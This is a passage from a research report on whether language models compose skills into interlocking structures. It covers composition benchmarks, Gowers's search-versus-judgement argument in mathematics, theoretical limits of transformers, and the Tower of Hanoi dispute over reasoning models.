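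Even so, some of the combinations were probably new. It is less clear whether GPT-4 composed them. The sentence limit does force at least two skills into the same sentence. In the answer about duelling, for example, the speaker combines metaphor and everyday physics by describing the fight as a dance and victory as no less certain than a dropped object hitting the ground. But another piece of physics would work just as well without changing the rest of the answer, so this is closer to what this report calls recombination.

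A follow-up by the same group suggests that models can learn to combine skills as a general ability. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, on texts by GPT-4 that each used one to three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the model on combining other kinds of skills, such as logic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. With three skills, the share of answers that earned full marks rose from 4 to 37 percent. Training only on texts with single skills raised it to just 5 percent, so the gain came mostly from practice in combining skills. With five skills, however, the model trained on all the texts earned full marks on only 2 percent of answers.

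### Skills that depend on earlier answers

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test from Arora's group that comes closer to testing composition. Skill²-Bench uses 558 skills from nine domains, including mathematics, coding and planning. Each task is a chain of two to ten questions, where each question after the first depends on the previous answer and comes from a different domain than the question before it. A model might derive a number, use it to plan a schedule, and then use the schedule to look something up in a table. The researchers also gave the models multi-step questions that needed only one skill, to measure how much switching between skills lowers performance.

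| Model | One skill at a time | Chains of different skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% |

GPT-5.5 keeps 94 percent of its score when it has to switch between skills, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B keeps 56 percent. If the larger models could only handle skills separately, their scores should have dropped sharply. Planning scores fall the most, with GPT-5.5 going from 58.2 to 44.5 percent. All these models are older than the best ones of December 2026.

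He and colleagues also measure how hard each switch is, using a ratio they call skill entropy:

skill entropy = (average accuracy on the two skills separately + 0.1) / (accuracy on the pair in sequence + 0.1)

If a model scores 80 and 60 percent on two skills separately but 60 percent on the pair, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. A ratio above 1 means that switching between the skills lowers accuracy. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the reference model, the hardest switch was from planning to extracting information. Science questions were easy on their own but among the hardest to switch into or out of, so a model's strength in a domain is a poor guide to how well it can use that domain in a larger task.

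The scores are averages over steps, so they look better than a count of finished chains would. If a model gets each step right 70 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a chain of ten without a mistake only about 3 percent of the time. Each step also depends only on earlier ones, so a later question never forces the model to revise an earlier answer, as a timetable or a difficult proof might. Skill²-Bench is therefore good evidence of composition over a few steps, but it doesn't test interlocking structures.

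### People recombine too

A more philosophical defence of the models compares them with people. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke takes up Patel's question and rejects the answer that models are structurally incapable of new ideas. He argues that people also get ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced. In his view, every human idea is connected to something the person has already encountered, so if depending on past material ruled out originality, people could not be original either.

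Goedecke's argument works well against sceptics who say that a model cannot create because it only rearranges its training data, since they must then explain what people do differently. But the argument is about the standard for creating, and it is not evidence of how well models meet that standard. His word "recombining" also covers both loose collections, such as a shuffled pack of cards, and structures whose parts fit together, and the dispute is about the difference between these. So his argument removes an objection to the claim that models compose, but it doesn't support any of that claim's premises.

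Goedecke would probably not object to that verdict, since he conceded that models had not yet produced notable ideas. Writing when OpenAI's o3 was in use, he considered whether big ideas come from physical experiments, which models could not do. He thought mathematics was the best counterexample, because a model could do mathematics on its own and yet no interesting results had appeared. Such results have since appeared, which favours his view that models faced no structural barrier.

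He was also unimpressed by systems that pair a model with a verifier. If a random number generator feeds a program that tests for primes, he wrote, the generator doesn't deserve credit for inventing new primes. The comparison is fair only where correct answers are common. About one in every 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime, so random guessing soon finds one. If only one candidate in a trillion is correct and a system succeeds after a few hundred attempts, most of its success comes from whatever chose the candidates.

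*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* tested how well 35 models and 75 people recruited online could connect random pairs, such as a blue whale and a mattress. The hardest task for both groups was blending, or finding an abstract structure that two things share and building a new concept on it. Models found a valid shared structure 43.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent for people. But for photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure with air pockets made by living gas exchange, which describes bread but not photosynthesis.

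Once a model had a valid structure, it described a coherent concept 97.1 percent of the time. The hard part was finding one idea that satisfied both sides, which is where the parts constrain each other most. Models also tended to converge, with one in five of the concepts they invented sharing at least two properties with another model's concept for the same pair. The comparison with people is rough, because the participants were not professional inventors, skipped questions counted as zero and language models did the judging. But it is enough to show that sceptics cannot safely use the ordinary person as a benchmark.

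### Single moves and whole arguments

Another argument is that models can already make each individual mental move one would expect from a smart person, and can chain two or three of them, but can't keep making the right move at the right moment. If so, models already have the basic abilities that composition requires, and a harness might supply the rest, for instance by having a second model monitor the first and prompt it to check an assumption or try another approach. Developers could then train the first model to do this on its own.

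The reply is that this list covers only the moves we notice because they leave traces in speech and writing. Much of the important work in thinking happens in small leaps that even the thinker cannot observe, so a model may imitate every visible move and still lack most of what produced them. Similarly, a toaster is simple compared with all the technology people had to develop to make one.

The reply is a convincing objection to the word "each", since nobody has a complete list of mental moves. It has less force against finished work. If a model produces a correct proof, it either made the hidden moves or did not need them. This is a good reason to judge composition by results rather than by a list of abilities.

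There is also some evidence that models struggle to judge which skill to use when. He and colleagues found that models most often failed in their chains by carrying on with the previous step's skill and form of answer, for example by giving a short number where the task called for a long passage. Among the strongest models, choosing the wrong skill roughly halved accuracy on that step. When they trained another small Qwen model and rewarded it only for correct answers, its score on the benchmark rose from 34.4 to 58.8 percent. The score reached 68.4 percent when they also had it name the skill before each answer and rewarded it for a sequence of skills about as hard as the correct one. This suggests that some of this judgement can be trained, at least in a small model.

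Greenblatt, whose work on filler text came up earlier, sees a different weakness. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a running series of posts, he described current models as "just not that 'smart' (yet)". He thinks they compensate with very broad knowledge and with rules of thumb that mostly apply to one domain. He borrows psychology's distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In people the two go together, partly because nobody has time to memorise everything. A model can have far more crystallized than fluid intelligence, so a performance that would reflect great intelligence in a person may reflect great knowledge in a model. Its compositions would still be real, but they would be less likely in fields where its knowledge is thin.

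### Reasoning like a person

Bubeck makes the strongest claim on this side, that the model behind the unit distance proof reasoned as a human would. He told Quanta Magazine that people don't use Lean when they reason.

The remark about Lean matters most for judging how much of the composing the model did itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean to check its work, so some of the credit for its proofs belongs to the checker. If OpenAI's model worked without one, the model itself had to reject the combinations that didn't fit.

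Whether it did so as a person would is much harder to establish. OpenAI's rewritten summary of the chain of thought can't settle the question, since even the original might not be a faithful record. Success alone doesn't settle it either. Quanta Magazine describes how hard it was in the 1990s to imagine that brute-force search could beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The computer's moves had to work together as well as a grandmaster's, but it found them in a very different way.

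The case for composition doesn't depend on models reasoning like people, and newer models may be doing so less. According to Greenblatt, GPT-6 Astra appears able to solve hard competition math problems without writing out any reasoning, while earlier models managed only basic word problems this way. Few people could solve such hard problems without pen and paper. Greenblatt warns that some of the problems may have been in the model's training data. If the result holds up, the network can combine many dependent steps internally, which would be better evidence of composition than any chain of thought.

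## The view that models compose by search, with weak judgement

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agrees that language models can prove difficult theorems, but doubts that they choose what to try as well as people do. In his blog post *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (12 August 2026), he credits them with two strengths. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics, so if a fairly standard argument solves a problem, a model will probably find it. They also work fast enough to try many approaches that fail. But they may lack a "nose", his word for the sense of whether an approach is making progress.

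He wrote this a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, which is roughly a system of symmetries that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. Another concerned how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when every pair is linked and each link has one of k colours. OpenAI's model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially with k, which Gowers had not necessarily expected to see settled in his lifetime. He called the results extraordinarily impressive, but argued that if models were better than everyone at all aspects of mathematics, they would be fast enough to produce far more of them. This argument soon became weaker. In September the Princeton mathematician June Huh said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI’s ability* that hundreds of AI-written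 papers were appearing every day, though few of those can have been major results.

### Why "good at counterexamples" is not the answer

Almost all of the most famous problems that models had solved by August were conjectures they disproved with counterexamples. These include the two above, the unit distance conjecture, and the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a system of polynomials can be inverted. This suggests a simpler theory, that models find counterexamples by making many quick guesses, only one of which has to work. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that the Jacobian result was exactly what he would expect of AI, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

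Gowers rejects this theory, partly because it is hard to say what a counterexample is. He compares two famous results:

- Vinogradov: there is an N such that for every odd n ≥ N there are primes p₁, p₂, p₃ with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n.
- Gluskin: there is a c > 0 such that for every n there are n-dimensional normed spaces X and Y with d(X, Y) ≥ cn.

A normed space is a space with a way of measuring length, and d measures how different two such spaces are. Both statements have the form "there is … such that for every … there are …", yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's result a theorem and Gluskin's an example. The difference is that Vinogradov had to make three primes add up to exactly n, whereas spaces of dimension n are trivial to find and Gluskin's difficulty was finding two so far apart. So logical form alone can't explain why a machine would be better at one than the other.

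Whether an example is also a counterexample depends on what people believed beforehand. Gowers doubts that many experts firmly believed all groups were sofic, and he had once looked for the kind of colouring that OpenAI's model found. A model's ability to find an object can't depend on whether mathematicians expected it to exist.

His broader objection is that nearly all mathematical research involves looking for something. To show that every object with property P also has property Q, a mathematician may look for a property R that follows from P and implies Q. To prove a statement by induction, they may look for a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one case to the next. If models were good at finding things in general, they would be good at proving theorems too.

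Later results support him. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Both conjectures are universal statements, and neither result is a counterexample.

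### Eight ways of finding an example

If models have an affinity for certain methods, and not for examples as such, the next step is to look at the methods. Gowers lists eight ways of finding an example and suggests which ones suit a model:

| Method | How it works | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Test standard examples one after another | Breadth and volume |
| Standard constructions | Combine basic examples through products, quotients or limits | Gowers doesn't say |
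| Metavariables | Leave the object unspecified, start proving that it works, and narrow it down as the proof requires | Judgement |
| Proving the opposite | Try to prove that no example exists, and see which lemma the proof would need | Judgement |
| Successive approximation | Guess, diagnose what went wrong, and guess again | Judgement |
| Just do it | Build the object in stages, securing one requirement at each | Breadth: the literature is full of cases |
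| Random choice | Show that an object chosen at random has some chance of working | Breadth, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
| Generic choice | Show that the objects that fail form a negligibly small set | Breadth |

Just-do-it proofs show why some methods need little judgement. To find an infinite decimal that is missing from an infinite list, we can choose a first digit that differs from the first digit of the first number, a second digit that differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on (avoiding 0 and 9, since some numbers have two decimal forms). Choosing one digit never prevents a suitable choice later, so the parts hardly constrain one another.

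A mathematician who wants an object x with property Q can start the proof with x as a metavariable, a placeholder to be filled in later, and may discover that x must also have property P. If every object of the form f(y) has property P, the mathematician can look for a y for which f(y) has property Q. This is a narrower version of the original problem, and the process may repeat many times. Each round looks like progress, but the narrower problem may be no easier or may have no solution, and the mathematician has to judge which steps are worth pursuing. Methods like this are the natural ones for building an interlocking structure.

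The method that Gowers doesn't classify could depend mainly on search or on judgement, depending on how many rounds it takes. With 20 basic examples and three ways of joining two of them, one round gives 3 × 20² = 1,200 new objects. A second round, using all 1,220, gives about 4.5 million, which a computer can test. A third gives about 6 × 10¹³, and at that point judging which objects look promising matters a great deal.

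Gowers's evidence that models lack a nose comes mainly from discussing open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro. It often proposed approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. Its answers also tended to end with the claim that it had reduced his question to a much narrower and more precise one, and this could happen five times in a row without obvious progress. This is what the metavariable method would look like without judgement. However, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it produced the ten results with an internal version of Astra, its next major model, so Gowers's evidence comes from an older model than the results do.

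His other evidence is that experts are often amazed by the models' solutions at first, then decide that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. Hint length quantifies this judgement as the amount of guidance an expert would need to reconstruct a proof.

### What pruning does to a search tree

A search tree with 10 choices at each of 12 steps has 10¹² paths. Someone who can tell which two choices at each step are worth pursuing has only 2¹² = 4,096 paths left. The table shows what happens with weaker pruning, and with twice as many steps:

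| Choices kept at each step | Paths, 12 steps | Paths, 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 244 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 531,441 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 4,096 | 17 million |

If a mathematician has time to explore 5,000 paths and a computer can explore a billion, both can find the proof for the 12-step problem, the mathematician by keeping two choices at each step and the computer by keeping five. The proof doesn't show which of them pruned better. On the 24-step problem, keeping five choices at each step gives the computer 6 × 10¹⁶ paths, so it fails. Keeping two gives the mathematician 17 million, so they fail too unless they can narrow half of the steps to a single choice, leaving 4,096 paths.

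So a problem can distinguish judgement from search only if its tree is too large to search with moderate pruning and great speed, but contains enough clues for an expert to prune it almost completely. Gowers calls these conditions "quite stringent". Without clues, the expert couldn't solve the problem either. The problem must also not closely resemble one solved in the literature, because a model could then borrow the judgement of whoever solved it.

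Pruning this hard also has to be accurate. If each cut has a 90 percent chance of keeping the right choice, that choice survives 12 cuts only 28 percent of the time and 24 cuts only 8 percent. A fast searcher can compensate by keeping more choices, but a slow one needs very good judgement about which to keep.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how well models already prune. Willison reports that, according to OpenAI, each of the ten problems cost less than $2,000 at OpenAI's token prices. If exploring one path cost a cent, that would pay for 200,000 paths. To search a 12-step tree on that budget, a model would have to discard more than seven of the ten choices at each step. Real proofs don't branch so regularly, and the figure leaves out the cost of training, where the model presumably learned what to discard. Still, such a small budget is hard to reconcile with anything close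 to blind search.

The Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, fits Gowers's account better, because people chose the direction and AI agents did much of the remaining work using an enormous amount of computing. *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents solved the problem in four days in September, mainly by following an approach that two Spanish researchers had developed.

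### Why judgement might not emerge

Gowers thinks that within a year or two, models may well learn to judge which directions are fruitful, simply through the way developers train them. But he gives two reasons why they might not. The first is that published proofs leave out the thinking that led to them, so the training data contains few examples of fruitful and fruitless directions. Human mathematicians don't see many of one another's failed attempts either, but they learn by doing research themselves.

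Reinforcement learning weakens that contrast, because it also teaches a model through its own attempts. The difficulty is deciding what to reward. In his introduction to *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the UCLA mathematician, Patel points out that Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older system. He says better theories survive such periods through judgement that nobody understands well enough to write into a training procedure.

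Perhaps a model can learn judgement without anyone writing down what good judgement is. A reader on Hacker News asks whether AlphaGo's move 37 already showed such judgement. AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions partly by playing against itself, without anyone defining a good position. But every game of Go soon has a winner, while it may take years to find out whether work on an open problem has succeeded. A model would have to learn judgement on problems with checkable answers and then apply it to open problems.

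Gowers's other reason is that a fast searcher has little need to prune unpromising paths, whereas people must prune ruthlessly because they are slow. A model might succeed with methods that would be far too inefficient for a person, and the rapid growth in the number of paths would show only on deeper problems. Developers do have some incentive to make models prune, since computing costs money and a model that wastes a limited budget on dead ends solves fewer problems.

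Gowers suggests changing the reward to penalise a model for exploring too many dead ends or taking the answer from the literature. Suppose a model earns one point for a solution and loses a thousandth of a point for each dead end. It then scores 0.995 if it solves a problem after five dead ends and 0.5 if it needs 500, whereas ordinary training would reward both equally. But some dead ends are useful. Successive approximation works by learning from wrong guesses, and an attempt to prove the opposite is valuable because of how it fails, so a crude penalty could discourage the methods that need judgement.

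It would also be hard to tell whether the change had worked. When a model has an idea that seems to require deep thought, it may have used an argument from the literature as a template and so relied on somebody else's deep thought. Gowers therefore proposes testing weaker models, partly shielded from the mathematical literature, on a carefully designed set of problems. In Korea JoongAng Daily, Huh imagines a more extreme version, asking whether an AI trained only on mathematics up to 1900 could independently match the advances of the following century.

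### The cap-set test

Gowers says he would be confident that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem concerns an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis, which has 3ⁿ points. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The card game Set is the case n = 4, where the points are the 81 cards and the largest collection without a valid set has 20.

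The question was how large a cap set can be as n grows. Before 2016, the best upper bound was only slightly better than 3ⁿ/n. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt lowered it to about 2.756ⁿ, using a technique that Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach had just introduced for a related problem. In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, the old bound allows a cap set to fill about a thousandth of the grid, and the new one allows about one part in 10³⁷. The earlier records came from Fourier analysis, which breaks a set down into waves. The new proof worked by counting polynomials and took only a few pages.

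Gowers recalls that the method was completely different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a lot of work quickly followed as people discovered what else it could be used for. He adds that a proof of this kind should seem natural in hindsight and be hard to find by accident.

This standard goes beyond pruning, which only selects from options already on the list. In 2016 the winning option was not on Gowers's list. The standard also tests for new methods, so a model could fail it and still compose large, interlocking proofs from known techniques. People may not agree on when a model has passed. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts an argument about whether the method was in the training data all along. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an obvious candidate, but it is 17 million lines of Lean, and mathematicians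 are still studying how it works.

### Search or judgement?

Some of Gowers's own experience doesn't fit the view that models succeed only after many failed attempts. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he wrote in July that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem on which he had spent considerable time. This does not refute him, because a single attempt by a reasoning model can contain many abandoned ideas. But the model must have identified which ideas to abandon without help from a person or a verifier.

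Even people who describe the models as searchers usually credit them with some ability to prune the search. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) attributes the Jacobian counterexample to learned intuition and extensive search. Powell, in *Condensed Energy + Refined Brute Force ≠ Intelligence*, dismisses a proof in percolation theory, the study of connected clusters in random networks, as "refined brute force". Yet he says that patterns from the training data narrowed an infinite set of derivations to a set the model could explore. The disagreement is about how many choices a model has to keep at each step, which nobody has measured for the best models.

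Mathematicians who spoke after the Navier–Stokes result were similarly divided. Antonio Auffinger of Northwestern University told The Straits Times that AI could now sustain long arguments without going off course, which it could not do a year earlier. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said that it was still not making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. Both could be right, because sustaining a long argument is a different skill from coming up with an unexpected idea.

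Gowers has revised his opinion of the models upwards several times. In May, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) described a "fairly large revision" after that model produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, he guessed that a model that could do that could do many other things. "I don’t want to say it’s all over," he said in Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, "but I certainly don’t want to say it’s not all over."

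Nine days later, in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he described the effect on his own research. His group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by understanding how people prove them. He said models can now clearly prove such theorems without the group's insights, so one of the group's main motivations has disappeared. He calls accepting this swallowing the "bitter lesson", a phrase from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human understanding.

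## Controlled tests of whether models can chain steps

Researchers study chaining by itself with artificial tasks, as Lake and Baroni did with SCAN, so that they can add one step at a time and see where the answers go wrong. Testing a language model on a famous theorem is a poor way to find what might stop it from combining steps, because the result also depends on what the model had read, how many attempts it made and who chose the problem, and nobody can vary these one at a time.

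### What one pass through a transformer can do

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer represents each input token as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. Within a layer, an operation called attention gives each token a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. Developers choose the number of layers when they design the network, so every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is.

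This is a problem for questions in which one lookup depends on the result of another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that names Frédéric Chopin's father and states the father's birthday. To answer "When was Chopin's father born?", the network has to find the father before it can look up his birthday. Mathematically, it has to compute f(g(x)), where g gives a person's father and f gives a person's birthday.

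They proved that a single layer can't do this reliably when there are too many people. The theorem applies whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where n is the number of people, H is the number of attention heads (units that perform attention in parallel), d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits in each number.

In the proof, Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and wants f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him who the father is. But Faye doesn't know whose birthday he needs, so she has to send her whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits if each entry has n possible values. In a single layer, the tokens that state the birthdays are in Faye's position. Attention averages them before they reach the end of the question, so they can pass on only H(d + 1)p bits. For example, a layer with H = 12 heads, d = 64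 numbers per head and p = 16 bits per number can pass on at most 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. A list for 2,000 people takes about 21,900 bits, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 14 percent on random questions.

This proof does not hold even for two layers, and modern models have dozens. For deeper networks, Peng and colleagues proved only a conditional result. If widely accepted conjectures about computer memory are true, a transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot solve certain problems in one pass, such as finding the output of a large logic circuit. Even then, the result applies only above some unknown problem size.

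*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without relying on the conjectures. A network with L layers has to be very wide to compose L functions in sequence over a long prompt, while a network with one more layer can be small. The theorem applies when H × d × p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for layers of the size in the example above, the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tokens. Bounds of this kind tend to overestimate what a device can do, as Peng and colleagues note, so real networks may fail much sooner. But the theorem doesn't show that any existing model is close to its limit.

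Writing intermediate steps removes the limit on depth, because each new pass can use every layer again, starting from what the model has already written. Chen and colleagues proved that even a one-layer network can compose L functions if it writes L steps. But the model may need many steps. Peng and colleagues proved a lower bound on how many steps a single layer must write to apply the same function repeatedly, and this bound doubles each time the number of possible values quadruples.

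So it's mathematically possible for a reasoning model to compose steps, but not guaranteed. Haotian Ye, who proved related results as a student at Peking University, makes this point in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. His proof concerns what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and training may not find those weights.

### Knowing the facts and joining them

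When a model gets a two-step question wrong, it may not know one of the facts, or it may know both and fail to join them. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, the drop in accuracy from questions about single facts to questions that combine them. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that this measure still mixes the two kinds of failure, because a model may answer a single-fact question correctly once without knowing the fact reliably.

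Their benchmark contains 390 questions about the order of historical events. In one, the model must put in order the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. A question counts only if the model gives the right answer about each fact consistently across several rewordings and answers each sub-question correctly on its own. If it then gets the main question wrong, the researchers count a composition failure.

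The tests used open models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Three of them correctly answered 88 to 90 percent of the reworded questions about individual facts, but they differed widely on questions that combine two facts. Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12 percent of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47 percent of the time. Questions that combine more facts were hard for all of them. Qwen2.5's failure rate rose to 70 percent with four facts and 81 percent with eight.

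Missing knowledge can't explain these failures. The researchers also gave Qwen2.5 questions about invented families, places and quantities, with every fact in the prompt. It passed the sub-questions in 36 cases and still got the main question wrong in 28 of them, going by the counts for each type of question. (The paper's own total, 88.9 percent, is higher than those counts allow.)

Much of the difficulty came from the standard prompt, which limited the models to one to four sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could use up to 16,000 tokens, its failure rate fell from 57 to 29 percent with four facts and from 92 to 23 percent with eight. It solved 23 of the 32 previously failed problems that the researchers could compare, a large effect in a small sample. All the failure rates are somewhat too high, because 70 of the 251 failures that the researchers examined were formatting or scoring errors.

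The type of question mattered as much as its length. With four facts and short answers, Qwen3 failed 39 percent of the time when it had to pick out the events after a given date, and 93 percent when it had to rank all the events. With extended reasoning, failures on ranking fell to 4 percent across all lengths, while failures on picking stayed at 53 percent. Picking involves separate comparisons, whereas in a ranking the place of one event depends on the others. This dependence apparently made ranking harder only when the model had too little room to reason.

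Yu and colleagues also found that training can improve composition without adding knowledge, though mainly on questions with the same number of facts as those in the training. They rewarded Qwen2.5 for correct answers to questions with two, four and six facts. Its failure rate fell from 79 to 28 percent on six-fact questions, but only from 81 to 72 percent on eight-fact questions. When they included eight-fact questions in the training, the failure rate on those questions fell to 36 percent. Training the model to imitate written reasoning instead made it slightly worse on four-fact questions than before training.

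### Multiplication and the zebra puzzle

The best-known early tests of longer chains are in *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 percent of the time. Multiplying by hand takes 9 single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers. If GPT-4 had made independent errors at a constant rate per product, its accuracy would have fallen to about 39 percent, so the accumulation of such errors does not fully explain the drop.

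They also used the zebra puzzle, which *Life International* magazine published in 1962. Its clues describe five houses whose residents differ in nationality, pets and so on, and the reader must work out who owns the zebra. The solution is a small interlocking structure, since putting the Englishman in one house rules out that house for everyone else and fixes its colour.

| Puzzle | Possible arrangements | GPT-4's success rate |
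|---|---|---|
| 2 houses, 2 attributes | 4 | 100% |
| 4 houses, 4 attributes | 331,776 | 10% |
| 5 houses, 5 attributes | about 25 billion | 0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on multiplication helped only with problem sizes in the training data. Dziri's team trained it on 1.8 million problems, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit ones. It then did very well on new problems of the same sizes, but got only 2 percent right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one. Dziri took this to mean the model had not learned the algorithm. That is probably correct for this model, but presenting the numbers differently might have helped. Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. The transformers' accuracy on 100-digit numbers was about 3 percent without extra information about each digit's position and 98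 percent with it.

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), tested whether learning the parts of a task makes the whole easier to learn. In one task, which uses words such as "ab4fq", the model takes the last two letters of a word, jumps to the word that begins with them, and repeats, writing down the neighbour of each word it visits. A network with 150 million weights first learned all the component skills separately. It then needed roughly ten times as many examples to learn the full task as it had needed for all the components together, and it learned no faster than a network that had never practised them. A simple search program that already had the components as building blocks learned the task from one example. This is strong evidence that ordinary training on answers does not lead a small transformer to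 reuse what it has learned. Neither study tested models trained with the long reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether reasoning models had overcome these problems. They used puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disc may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. The player has to move the top n − 1 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the others back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, or 2ⁿ − 1. Seven discs need 127 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

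The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models. On moderately hard puzzles the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight discs. As the reasoning models approached their limit, they began to write less, although most of their token allowance was unused. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

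Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* welcomed the study as support for Kambhampati's criticism of reasoning models. The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- *Output limits.* A move takes about ten tokens, so a model with 64,000 tokens can list the moves for at most 12 discs. Models also cut their lists short on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".
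- *Impossible puzzles.* In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the researchers had scored these cases as failures.
- *Knowledge of the method.* When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials.

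In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. But they pointed out that a limit on output can't explain errors near the start of a solution. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Lawsen had conceded that most models failed well before they ran out of tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the Hanoi and River Crossing experiments and found that the models still had trouble at around eight discs and that output limits were only part of the reason.

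Lawsen's programs are weak evidence that models can build new structures. A recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so writing one is mostly recall. Goedecke argued that giving models the algorithm in the prompt did not help because they already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the experiment with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers, and the algorithm did not help there either.

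### How small errors add up

Small error rates compound over long chains of steps. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 steps of a chain right about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Checking changes the sum. Suppose the model checks every step, catches nine out of ten errors and redoes the steps that fail. The chance that a wrong step survives falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent:

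| Steps | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 127 (seven discs) | 28% | 88% |
| 255 (eight discs) | 8% | 77% |
| 1,023 (ten discs) | 0.003% | 36% |

The chain can be about ten times as long with the same reliability. The gain is smaller if a model tends to overlook its own mistakes when it checks its work, and larger if an outside test reveals the errors, such as when a harness runs a program.

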